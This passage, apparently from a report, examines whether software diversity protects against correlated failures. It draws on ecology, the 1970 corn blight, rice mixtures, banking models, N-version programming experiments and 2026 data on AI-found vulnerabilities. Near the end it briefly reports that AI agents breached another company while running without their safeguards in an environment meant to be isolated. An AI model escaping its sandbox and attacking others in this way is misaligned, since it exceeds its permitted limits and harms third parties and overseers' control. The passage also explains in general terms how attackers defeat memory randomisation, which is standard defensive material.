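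Later work showed that stability depends heavily on the kind of interaction. In a real food web the effects come in pairs, because a predator gains when its prey loses. Stefano Allesina and Si Tang modelled this in *Stability Criteria for Complex Ecosystems* (2011). With σ = 0.5 and C = 0.1, a random community becomes unstable at 40 species, but a predator–prey community only at about 300. According to the published abstract, however, competition and mutual help are destabilising, and a realistic food-web structure makes predator–prey networks less likely to be stable. Liu, Hu and Gore (2024), in *Ecosystem stability relies on diversity difference between trophic levels*, found that the total number of species matters less than how unequally they are divided among feeding levels. According to *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems* (2024), even a random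 system can become more stable as it grows. There is still no general law that variety makes a system stable or unstable.

### Why the total can be steadier than its parts

"Stability" also covers several different properties, as *Linking biodiversity and ecosystems* points out. May asked whether every species in a community returns to its old numbers. A farmer cutting hay cares about the total yield and cares little if one grass replaces another.

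Suppose that a meadow has S species and that each varies from year to year with variance σ². (Here σ measures how much one species fluctuates, not how strongly species interact.) Let ρ be the correlation between any two of them, which is 0 if they vary independently and 1 if they rise and fall in step. The variance of their average is

σ²[(1 − ρ)/S + ρ]

Only the first term shrinks as the number of species grows. With ρ = 0.3, two species bring the variance down to 0.65σ², four to 0.475σ² and ten to 0.37σ². It stays above 0.3σ² however many species there are. Ecologists call this averaging the "portfolio effect". They use the term "insurance" when species respond differently to the same event, for instance when a drought-tolerant grass spreads into space left by a less tolerant one. The correlation can then be negative, which makes the total even steadier.

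The formula also applies to the 1,000 firms. If four platforms contain the same library, the figures in that example give a correlation of about 0.19 between the failures of any two. The variance of the yearly loss is then 0.39 of what it would be under a monoculture, compared with 0.25 for independent platforms, and adding platforms with the same library could not reduce it below 0.19. Grass grows without help into the gap left by another plant, but a surviving software platform takes over a failed platform's work only if somebody has prepared for it.

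Ecologists tested the portfolio effect by sowing grassland plots with different numbers of species and measuring plant growth every year. David Tilman's long-running experiments in Minnesota are the best known. Total growth varied less in the plots with more species, although the individual species in those plots varied more, so Elton and May could both be right. *Will a large complex model ecosystem be viable?* reports that diverse communities tend to be more productive and less variable in laboratory and field experiments. These experiments are better evidence than comparisons of steady rainforests with fluctuating arctic communities, which differ in climate as well as diversity. But the plots mostly had to withstand weather, which does not target the weakest plants as an attacker would.

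### The corn blight of 1970

Crop disease more closely resembles an attack, and the most famous example of disease striking a uniform crop is American corn. To produce hybrid seed, companies cross two lines of corn and must keep the female line from pollinating itself. Workers used to do this by pulling off its tassels by hand, but from the early 1960s seed companies bred in a trait called Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which leaves a plant without working pollen. Bauer reports in *The Corn Blight Problem* that an estimated 85 to 90% of American corn had the trait by 1970. Farmers could not easily tell, because they bought the seed under many names. Pat Mooney, a critic of the seed industry, wrote in 1979 that the many brands had "disguised the fundamental genetic uniformity" of the crop (quoted in *Hybrid Seeds in History and Historiography*). Separate brand names hide the use of OpenSSL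 across rival software products in much the same way.

The trait turned out to make corn susceptible to a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. The strain had appeared in the Philippines in 1961 and reached the Corn Belt in 1969 (Bruns, 2017, *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*). An earlier warning had come from yellow leaf blight. The University of Wisconsin's *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (2025) describes how two of the university's plant scientists grew lines of corn that were identical except for the trait, and only the lines with the trait fell ill.

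In 1970 southern corn leaf blight spread from Florida in late February to Minnesota and Ontario by late August. Bauer put the harvest about 700 million bushels below a forecast of 4.8 billion, a shortfall that includes damage from drought. Some fields were nearly a total loss. Bruns estimates that the blight destroyed 15% of the crop, at a cost of $1 billion, and *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* gives about 16%.

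If nearly nine in ten corn plants were susceptible and the country lost 15% of its crop, the average susceptible field lost about a sixth of its yield. The fungus also needed warm, damp weather, and the drought that hurt the western Corn Belt held the blight back there. In 1971 the fungus was present earlier than the year before, but the country had record yields, partly because growers had planted more resistant seed than expected. Bauer considered cool, dry weather in July and August the most important reason. Software has no equivalent of weather that could stop an exploit from working across half the country.

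*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned* presents the epidemic as an unlucky result of a useful technology and rejects the usual account that the breeders blundered. This is a fair point about blame, but the epidemic still fits the 1,000-firm example, which predicts that a monoculture will do well for years and then fail badly in one. The blight was a single event, so it cannot show how often such years come, and there was no comparison country that grew mixed corn through the same summer.

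### Mixed rice in Yunnan

Rice blast is a fungal disease that spreads by airborne spores. Farmers in the Chinese province of Yunnan mostly grew hybrid rice, which resists it fairly well, and only tiny plots of glutinous (sticky) rice, which is worth more but very susceptible. *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (Zhu, Mundt and colleagues, 2000) reports a trial in which farmers planted one row of glutinous rice for every four rows of hybrid. The trial covered 812 hectares in five townships in its first year and 3,342 hectares in ten townships in its second. It included fields of each variety alone, which gave it the comparison that the corn blight lacked.

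In the mixed fields, blast was 94% less severe on the glutinous rice, which yielded 89% more. The hybrid yielded as much as it did alone. Its losses to blast fell by 25% in the first year and 55% in the second, according to Oregon State University's *Rice research* (2000). Berkelaar (2004) notes that farmers had stopped spraying fungicide by the end of the trial. Because they harvested by hand, they could easily keep the two kinds of grain apart.

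This is the strongest evidence for deliberate diversity in agriculture, but some of the benefit came from causes that have no equivalent in computing. Glutinous rice is 35 to 40 cm taller than the hybrid, so in a mixed field its heads stand in drier air. Castro (2001), in *Cultivar Mixtures*, reports later measurements in which mixing cut the number of mornings with 100% humidity from 20 to 2.2. The two rices also belong to different subspecies, and *Pathogen effectors and plant immunity determine specialization of the blast fungus* proposes that strains adapted to one were weak on the other. If so, this pair was unusually favourable for mixing.

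Other mixtures have done less well. Berkelaar notes that not every combination in the Yunnan research controlled blast. *Genetic diversity of the rice blast pathogen and rice varieties* (Zhou, Fan and colleagues, 2001) reports on combinations of five varieties in Jiangsu province, where the best control ranged from 46% to 97% depending on the group. In a wheat trial reported in *Mix and manage*, mixtures had less blast but tended to have more of another leaf disease.

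Mixing varieties can also reduce yield when there is no disease. Song (2024) combined 1,255 observations from 38 publications on rice. Without disease, hybrid rice in a mixture yielded 0.92 times as much as it did alone. Where disease had reached every plant in the unmixed crop, it yielded 1.06 times as much. If the ratio rises in a straight line between those points, mixing increases the hybrid's yield only when more than about 57% of the plants in the unmixed crop would be diseased.

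### How a mixture slows a disease

Castro describes four ways that mixing crop varieties can reduce disease. Susceptible plants stand further apart, so fewer spores reach them. Resistant plants catch airborne spores. A spore that lands on a plant it cannot infect may still trigger that plant's defences, which then work better against other strains. The mixture can also change humidity and dew, as it did in Yunnan.

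In 1969 the plant scientist Kurt Leonard published a formula for how mixing immune plants into a crop slows disease. If a share m of the plants is susceptible and the rest are immune, then after n generations of the pathogen the infection on susceptible plants is mⁿ times what it would be in a crop of only susceptible plants. With half the plants susceptible, infection after five generations is 1/32, or about 3%, of what it would otherwise be. Because the reduction compounds with each generation, mixtures work best against pathogens that reproduce many times in a season.

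Mixtures reduce disease much less in the field than the formula predicts. When Mundt and Leonard grew maize with a quarter of the plants susceptible to rust, the formula implied 75% less rust after one generation and over 99% less after four. Castro lists a 50% reduction for their work. The formula assumes that spores scatter evenly over the field, but many land on the plant they came from or on its neighbours. For the same reason, mixtures help less when each plant is large, so they suit cereals better than apple trees. A country where half the firms run one system and half run another resembles a mixed orchard, because an infection can spread freely within a firm whose machines all run the same system.

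Adding more varieties brings diminishing returns, as expected from the portfolio formula. In Mundt's wheat trials, mixtures of two varieties had 31% less stripe rust than the same varieties grown alone. The reduction was 42% with three varieties, 49% with four and 48% with five, although he tested only one five-variety mixture.

Planting a mixture of crop varieties only slows an epidemic, but that is often enough for a farmer, because the crop ripens before the disease has run its course. An attack on a computer network has no growing season to end it, so slowing it helps only if owners use the extra time to patch. This is why halving a platform's share did so little against Slammer.

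### The same theory applied to banks

May himself applied his ideas to banking. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England had compared the financial system to an ecosystem in a 2009 speech, *Rethinking the financial network*, and in 2011 he and May published *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems*. They thought banks had become similar before the 2007 crisis because each had spread its investments widely and managed them with the same risk models.

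Haldane and May illustrated the danger with N banks and N kinds of asset, each of which has a small chance ε of losing enough value to ruin a bank that holds nothing else. If every bank holds a different asset, each fails with probability ε and all fail together with probability ε^N. If every bank holds an equal share of every asset, the banks are identical, so they all fail together, with probability N^N ε^N/N!. With four banks and ε = 5%, spreading the investments is sensible for each bank because it cuts that bank's risk of failure from 5% to about 0.007%, a factor of 750. But it also raises the chance that all four fail together almost elevenfold, from 0.0006% to 0.007%. A firm that buys the most popular software platform does not get this statistical protection, but it too gains from a choice whose risk falls partly on others.

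Haldane and May gave connections as much weight as variety. When a bank fails, its creditors split the loss, so the shock weakens as it spreads. But when failing banks sell assets in a hurry, prices drop for everyone and the shock grows. An exploit is more like the hurried sale, since it loses no strength when an attacker reuses it. Haldane and May recommended that regulators require the largest financial reserves from the banks whose failure would do the most harm, and that they divide the system into modules to contain failures, much as May's 12 species had become more stable when arranged in blocks. The software counterparts of those banks are the well-connected machines in Gorman's simulations.

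*Nature* printed two replies in the same issue. In *Proposing policy by analogy is risky*, the physicist Neil Johnson objected that a tiny change in the assumptions of such a model can turn a stable system into an unstable one, so nobody should base policy on it before testing it against financial data. The history of May's criterion supports him, since Allesina and Tang raised the limit from 40 species to about 300 just by pairing the signs of the interactions. The economist Thomas Lux sided with Haldane and May because economists had neglected how banks affect one another, but he too wanted researchers to map the real connections. Haldane and May had admitted that today's ecosystems are the survivors of a long evolution and that financial systems are not. Their evidence from actual markets was little more than the observation that the largest banks had become more concentrated and were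 in trouble, while the top hedge funds were less concentrated and were doing better.

### Where computers differ from crops

Attackers, unlike spores, choose their targets. A crop mixture works largely because most spores land on plants they cannot infect, but an attacker with a list of vulnerable machines doesn't need to try any others. A resistant computer also doesn't shield the vulnerable one beside it, unless its owner has set it up as a barrier, because internet messages go straight to their destination. Castro's third mechanism has a rough counterpart, since a failed attack on one system can leave traces that warn the owners of others.

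An attacker can also carry exploits for several systems at once. The equivalent in crops is a complex race, a strain that can overcome several resistance genes. Mixtures tend to favour the evolution of such strains, but Castro explains that they often infect each variety less efficiently than a specialist would, which can keep them from taking over. Farmers on the Yuanyang rice terraces in Yunnan have grown traditional varieties for centuries without significant outbreaks, even though *Coevolution with spatially structured rice landraces maintains multiple* found generalist strains of blast there. *The variety mixture strategy assessed in a G × G experiment* left open whether generalists would eventually defeat a modern mixture. Attackers don't have the same handicap, because adding a second exploit doesn't make the first less effective. The protection from software diversity might therefore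 not last as long as it has on the terraces.

Software can be repaired faster than crops. After the 1970 blight, seed companies had to grow resistant seed before farmers could plant it. Resistance to rice blast usually breaks down within three to five years, according to Zhou and colleagues, and breeders then have to find another gene. A software supplier can send a patch to millions of machines in a day. But it can spread a fault the same way, just as seed suppliers spread the corn trait to nearly every field as an improvement.

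Crops and software differ in how much separate kinds have in common, and this difference is the hardest to judge. The two rices in Yunnan belonged to subspecies with different defences, and farmers could tell them apart by sight. Programs that share a library or a mistake show no such visible sign of it. The benefit of diversity depends on ρ, which software researchers have to measure by having several teams write the same program and counting how often the versions fail together.

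## Tests of whether different programs have different flaws

In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming to give software the protection that spare parts give hardware. Separate teams write a program to the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. By the mid-1980s, Airbus's A310 airliner relied on two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. The reliability calculation for N-version programming assumes that versions fail independently. Under that assumption, two versions that each fail once in 1,000 runs should fail together once in a million runs.

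### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Knight and Leveson gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss it with one another. It described a simplified missile-defence program that read simulated radar points, checked 15 geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student because a common set might have removed flaws that the versions shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random tests and compared the answers with those of a program they had already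 checked at length. A version failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs was wrong.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the million tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently, each at its observed rate, that would have happened on about 126. Three or more failed together on 704 tests, compared with less than one expected under independence. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

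Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. They thought none came from an unclear specification. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This omission made one version fail 231 tests and another fail 37, because the rest of their code differed. The first version also failed all 37 of those tests.

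Programs with the same mistake can fail on different tests. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. This flaw caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one of them fail on the same test only eight times.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students attacked the experiment in print and at professional meetings. Nearly five years after first presenting the results, Knight and Leveson quoted their critics and answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

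One complaint was that the study had measured a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". Knight and Leveson answered that their versions failed on an average of 0.07% of tests, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though they acknowledged that the UCLA tests might have been unusually hard. Experience did not seem to prevent coinciding failures either. One participant with more than ten years of professional scientific programming made faults whose failures coincided with those of a student who had never worked as a programmer.

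The critics also said that their own results differed. In a UCLA study of six versions, only one of the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance had appeared in two versions. Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults does not test independence, since many of the faults that made their own versions fail together had looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. They added that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms, so its versions had nearly the same design. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics had produced 20 versions at four universities for *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, and these did not fail independently either.

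The evidence on independence favors Knight and Leveson. The NASA-led team tested it and reached the same conclusion, whereas Knight and Leveson could find no such test in the papers on UCLA's six versions. It is less clear whether a more careful process would reduce the correlation. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded from a formal model that minor differences in how people develop software would do little to prevent faults that make versions fail together. But a later experiment by Cai and colleagues found far fewer coincident failures when the programmers were better trained and the specification was stable. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in testing, which is that debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions more alike.

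Voting did help, despite the correlation. The average version failed about 700 of the million tests. A group of three failed a test when at least two of its versions were wrong, and the average group failed about 40. If the versions had failed independently, it would have failed about 1. The 17-fold improvement is useful, but it does not support the claims of extreme reliability that some engineers had made. US regulators want critical systems on airliners to fail no more than about once in a billion hours, and Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at such low failure rates.

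### Why some inputs defeat everyone

NASA researchers had already worked out why independence is the wrong thing to expect. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, built their model on how prone programmers are to make mistakes that coincide. In the usual notation, θ(x) is the probability that a randomly chosen programmer writes a version that fails on input x. For any one input, two programmers who work separately both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs that the program meets in use, this gives

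P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Independence would give only the first term, E[θ]². The second term, the variance, is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose θ is 0.1 on a hard 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. An average version then fails on 0.1% of inputs, and if failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million. But both fail on 1% of the hard inputs, so they fail together on one input in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. The correlation between the two versions' failures is only about 0.1, so even a low correlation can remove nearly all the protection that independence would have provided against rare failures.

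A majority vote among three such versions fails on 0.028% of inputs, 3.6 times less often than a single version. If the versions failed independently, the vote would fail over 300 times less often. If more than half of all programmers fail on the hard inputs, voting makes things worse, because the majority is usually wrong on those inputs. Eckhardt and Lee therefore worked out a condition under which several versions beat one.

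Programs written by different people can fail on the same inputs. For *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of programs that people had submitted years earlier to a website that marks programming exercises. In one exercise, called 3n+1, a program must examine every number between two given whole numbers. On 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, about 43% of the human programs failed. The tests paired each first number from 1 to 100 with each second number from 1 to 50, and the first number is larger in exactly 3,725 of those pairs. Many people had evidently written programs that count upwards from the first number, without considering that the second might be smaller.

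Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions that come from different processes, such as teams that must use different programming languages or methods. If process A has difficulty θ_A and process B has difficulty θ_B, then

P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance can be negative, so two versions can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If one method is weak on 1% of inputs and the other on a different 1%, the versions never fail together. If the two weak areas overlap by half, and each version has a 0.1 chance (θ) of failing on any input in its weak area, joint failure is still 50 times likelier than under independence. Almeida and colleagues found that the choice of languages affected how often human-written programs failed together. Pairing C with C++, which are closely related, gave little more protection than pairing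 two programs in the same language. Pairing C++ with Java or Pascal gave more, but generally still less than independence would.

All of these figures describe accidents, in which inputs arrive at random. Attackers search for the inputs that cause failures, so against them it matters whether any input defeats both versions, however rare it is. Knight and Leveson's table of failures across the two universities gives a rough idea of how often such an input exists. It covers 162 pairs of programs, and in 90 of them testing found at least one fault in both programs. In 36 of those 90, at least one of the million tests made both programs fail. The other 54 pairs never failed together, which is some encouragement that diversity could stop an attack. But a determined attacker would search much more effectively than random tests do, so 36 is a minimum for the pairs that can fail together. Fewer of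 those failures may be useful to an attacker, because most wrong answers from a program do not let anybody take control of it.

### Shared parts and hidden differences

Students in an experiment write their programs from scratch, but companies build on existing code. Google's Chrome, Microsoft's Edge and Opera are rival web browsers that all use the open-source Chromium code, so an office that splits its staff between Chrome and Edge still relies on one browser engine. Android phones from competing makers run the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, as do most web servers and many home routers.

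When someone finds a flaw in shared code, each supplier has to patch its own product, and suppliers rarely do so on the same day. Attackers can learn from the first patch what to look for in the products that still lack it. A user who updates one program may still have the same flaw in another program on the same computer.

*PatchyBFT* (Vogel, Berger and Kapitza, 2026) cites work by Garcia and colleagues, who looked for vulnerabilities common to several operating systems and concluded that using a mixture helps a system withstand intruders. Operators can get this variety without writing any software, because many operating systems share a standard interface for programs, and many databases share one too. But the variety protects only the layer that varies, so if every machine runs the same application, a flaw in that application affects them all.

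Even a different programming language leaves many flaws in place. Vogel and colleagues quote an estimate that rewriting C programs in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, would have fixed at most 58.2% of their vulnerabilities. Ethereum, a blockchain that handles billions of dollars, has a handful of independently written versions of its core program, but Vogel and colleagues say its operators rarely take advantage of this variety.

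Systems running the same software may not all be open to the same attack, so uniformity can be as deceptive as variety, as Ranum argued against Geer. Heartbleed was in OpenSSL 1.0.1 but not in the older 1.0.0 and 0.9.8, so servers that had put off upgrading were safe from it. Some flaws matter only when the owner has switched on a particular feature. Similarly, the programs of the four students who made the same cosine mistake seldom failed on the same input. This protection is accidental, however, and an attacker can often overcome it by adapting an exploit to each version, which takes skilled work that AI makes cheaper.

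### What random variation stops

The most common form of artificial diversity is address space layout randomisation, which Microsoft added to Windows Vista. Many exploits corrupt a program's memory to make the program jump to a particular location, such as a piece of its own code that is useful to the attacker. If the operating system puts the code somewhere different each time, the attacker has to guess where it is.

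If randomisation can place a program's code at any of 65,536 starting positions, and an attacker sends the same exploit once to each of a million computers, the exploit will succeed on about 15 of them. On most of the others, the program will jump to the wrong place and crash. Randomisation therefore protects owners well against theft, but it does much less to prevent correlated failure, because most of the programs still crash at once. The outage may be short if the programs restart and the attacker does not try again.

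Attackers can get around memory layout randomization in several ways. If the program restarts with the same layout after each crash, an attacker can keep guessing. At 100 guesses a second, finding the right one of 65,536 positions takes about five and a half minutes on average. Modern 64-bit computers allow far more positions, which makes plain guessing impractical, so attackers usually look for a second flaw that reveals an address. If the system moved a whole block of code as a unit, one address in the block is enough to work out the others. Heartbleed let attackers read data from memory whatever the layout was.

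Randomising compilers go further by making each copy of a program different. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and a randomising one may reorder functions, pad the memory they use or split one function into two. An attacker who obtains a leaked address from one copy then learns little about another. A related defence runs two differently arranged copies on the same input and compares them. An exploit that depends on the layout of one copy should make the other misbehave, and the system can then stop both.

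Giving each copy of a program a different layout does not help if the program does the wrong thing by design. Vogel and colleagues describe a flaw in Themis, a system that keeps several computers in agreement. Themis did not properly check who had sent a message, so one computer could impersonate another. Every copy of Themis would have accepted the forged message, whatever its layout. Vogel and colleagues write that such techniques can obscure vulnerabilities but cannot remove them. Removing a flaw like this one requires different logic, and therefore a second program.

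### Mistakes in code written by AI

Language models can write a second program in minutes, which removes much of the cost that confined N-version programming to railways, aircraft and a few other uses. The question is whether their programs differ more than those of 27 students. Early evidence about flaws in AI-written code was discouraging. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites a formal analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, in which at least 62% of the programs were vulnerable and the models made broadly the same errors. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) also found the same vulnerabilities in code from different models, and names the models' training data as the most plausible source.

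Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini to write the same three office scripts. Of the 17 types of flaw found in the nine scripts, nine appeared in code from all three assistants. However, a different AI reviewed the scripts and could list no more than five flaws in each. It listed exactly five every time, so the limit may have hidden differences between the assistants. Copilot has also relied heavily on OpenAI's models, so it and ChatGPT may not have been very independent. And the same exploit does not necessarily work on two programs with the same type of flaw.

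A closer test repeats the 1986 experiment with AI in place of the students. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original missile specification to five coding agents, which are programs that let a language model write and test code by itself. They tried 69 combinations of 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of these produced a program that passed 200 tests. On a million random tests, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, a better record than the students'. But two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently.

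Most of this came from one geometry problem. One of the conditions requires the program to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. When the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them is far larger than needed. The mistake appeared across agents and languages. Programs written in Python failed together on 419 tests, and the count was the same for Rust and for Pascal.

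Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Across all 17,296 possible groups of three, majority voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This threefold reduction is well short of the 17-fold reduction for the students' programs, because so many agents had made the same mistake. Voting was most valuable for protecting against a very bad program. The worst single version failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times.

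In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test, with 224 contest problems, twelve models, five programming languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed basic checks, then compared which tests each pair of programs failed. About 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than they would by chance, and this rose to 72% on extreme inputs such as the largest permitted number. Majority voting among five programs raised the share of completely correct results from 88% to 91%. That gain was 44% of what independent failures would have brought, and the figure fell to 24% when all five programs came from the same model.

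Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs by hand. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same error of looking at a grid's overall dimensions and ignoring how its contents were arranged. Counting different failures can therefore make a group of programs look more diverse than it is. The best single model was correct 98% of the time, while voting with the best combination of two models reached 97%, so a developer with access to a clearly superior model may gain nothing by adding weaker ones. The study did not test the largest models, and contest problems are much smaller than real software.

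Researchers disagree about whether better models will reduce this problem. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, apparently because they avoided the simple errors that weaker models shared. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites the opposite finding from Goel and colleagues, that models' errors become more correlated as the models improve. Nogueira and colleagues compared programs on the same tests, whereas Goel and colleagues measured how often models agree on wrong answers. Both findings could be true if better models make fewer mistakes but nearly every model makes the ones that remain.

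### Using AI to create diversity

Asking a model explicitly for variety makes its programs more varied, though still less varied than people's. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) measured how many distinct approaches a set of correct programs contains, using a score that equals 1 when all the programs are alike and rises towards the number of programs as they diverge. Human solutions to its 1,000 test problems scored 14.27 on average. Fifty attempts by the most varied of 24 models scored 4.84, and a mixture from all 24 models scored 6.69. Showing a single model its earlier solutions and asking for a different one raised the score to 8.83, which was about 70% of the human level when the numbers of programs were equal. The models also tended to use whichever approach was already more popular among people.

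This seems to conflict with the finding by Nogueira and colleagues that mixing models helped and changing the prompt did almost nothing. But their prompt only asked for an unconventional solution and did not tell the model what it had already written. They also measured failures, while Jangra and Muresan measured methods, and two programs can use different methods and still fail to handle the same case. Nobody has yet shown that the extra variety from repeated prompting makes programs fail more independently.

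Pairing AI-written programs with human-written ones looks more promising. Almeida and colleagues compared the old human solutions with programs by 14 models and calculated how much less often a pair fails than a single program, counting a pair as failing only when both programs were wrong.

| Exercise and failure rate of a single program | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each | If failures were independent |
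|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, 1 in 10,000 | 168 times better | 3,345 times | 6,342 times | 10,000 times |
| Factovisors, 1 in 100,000 | 212 times better | 119 times | 407 times | 100,000 times |

The mixed pairs did best in both exercises, and in parts of the 3n+1 data they did better than they would have if their failures were independent, as Littlewood and Miller had said was possible. The commercial models almost never made the mistake with reversed numbers that so many people had made. In a third exercise, however, the AI programs failed together. The models wrote programs that failed nearly every test far more often than people did, perhaps because the programs did not follow the required output format exactly.

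These factors are less impressive than they sound. The exercises are old puzzles, so the models may have seen solutions in training. The most reliable groups contain few faulty programs, so a single remaining fault can change the result greatly, and one combination came out 2.9 million times better. The calculation also assumes that someone can tell which of two conflicting answers is right. When nobody can, the conflict shows only that at least one program is wrong.

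PatchyBFT shows how AI could diversify software already in use. Vogel and colleagues worked on programs that keep several computers in agreement even if some break down or an attacker takes them over. A common design needs four computers to tolerate one that misbehaves. If all four run the same program, one exploit can capture them all, and the design no longer protects against the attacker. PatchyBFT has language models rewrite the program function by function, tests whether each replacement still behaves correctly, and compares the compiled code to confirm that it differs. It could replace up to 65% of the code this way.

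In a small trial, the models rewrote three functions with known flaws, including the impersonation flaw in Themis, without any hint of the flaws. All three flaws disappeared. Randomising a program's layout can never remove a flaw, but three successes do not establish a rate, and a rewrite can also introduce new flaws. Vogel and colleagues measure only how much the code differs, and leave open whether different models can write versions that fail independently. Knight and Leveson's students also wrote very different code, and their programs still failed together.

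*Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that the arithmetic for two versions also applies when one AI writes a program and another reviews it, because a flaw gets through only if the writer makes it and the reviewer misses it. Suppose a writer introduces a flaw in 10% of tasks and a reviewer misses 10% of flaws. If their weaknesses are unrelated, 1% of tasks end with an undetected flaw. If both are weak on the same fifth of tasks, where each fails half the time, the figure is 5%. Nobody has yet measured this overlap directly for AI systems that write, defend and attack the same software. Mitchell's report that AI scanners seldom flag the same flaws suggests that reviewers may differ more than writers do. Tools that work on other principles, such as programs that check code against fixed rules or prove properties of it mathematically, do not share a model's blind spots for the kinds of flaw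 they cover.

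## Measurements of how AI has changed flaw discovery and repair

The models of discovery and repair depend on how much faster AI finds flaws, how soon attackers exploit them, how quickly owners repair them, and how often two searchers find the same one. These quantities have to be measured, and companies and researchers published figures for all of them in 2026. Many of the figures come from firms that sell AI models or security services, and several figures that look alike measure different things.

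### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest between automated systems that searched open-source code for planted flaws and wrote patches for them. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, and that criminals and groups linked to governments were using AI to assist their attacks.

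In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release the model to the public. Selected organisations could use it through Project Glasswing to find and fix flaws in their own software. AI Beat (2026) reports that the model found 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found in a similar version. This comparison is the nearest thing to a measured value of k, the AI speed-up in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, but it compares one AI model with another and covers only one program.

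By 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026), its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, mostly in open-source software. Security firms engaged by Anthropic reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. That is a high rate for an automated tool, although the firms counted a flaw as confirmed even if somebody had already reported it or its maintainers were unlikely to fix it. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, checked Anthropic's published figures in September and found many discrepancies, but still called such tools very useful for discovering flaws.

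After confirming a flaw, an attacker still has to turn it into control over the program, often by combining several flaws and defeating protections such as randomised memory layout. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests this ability with cyber ranges, practice networks that a model must break into and work through step by step. Resilient Cyber reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's ranges, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did the same.

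AI has also exploited flaws outside tests. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had breached another company, Hugging Face, while running without their usual safeguards in an environment meant to be isolated. According to Carrier Management (2026), the breach took hours, whereas a person would probably have needed weeks.

Exploit counts overstate how many exploits attackers can use. VulnCheck (2026) recorded more than 14,400 exploits in 2025 for 10,480 of that year's flaws. Much of the growth over 2024 came from AI-written demonstration code, some of which did not work.

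### What the vulnerability counts measure

Most counts of published vulnerabilities rely on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which gives each reported flaw a number and a public record. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 100,222 records for 2026 on the afternoon of 13 November. Another tally, CVE.ICU, counted 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025.

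CVE counts have risen faster than forecast. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that FIRST, an international association of security teams, forecast in the middle of the year that the full-year total would be roughly 66,000, more than 46% above its original forecast. The total passed 66,000 in September, according to monthly figures in *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset kept by the AI research group Epoch AI.

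The largest suppliers are also fixing far more flaws. Oracle fixed 1,449 in its July update, against 309 a year earlier, and Google fixed 433 in one update of its Chrome browser, against 11 in the equivalent update of 2025. Carrier Management, citing Bloomberg for these figures, also gives 642 for Microsoft in July, while Hendrix and Faler give 622. The lower figure is probably the size of Patch Tuesday, Microsoft's monthly release, and the higher one probably covers all of July, including fixes issued on other days. Microsoft has since passed its July record. Cisco Talos (2026), the security research group of the network-equipment maker Cisco, counted 975 flaws in the September release and 1,415 in October's, against an average of about 100 a month before June.

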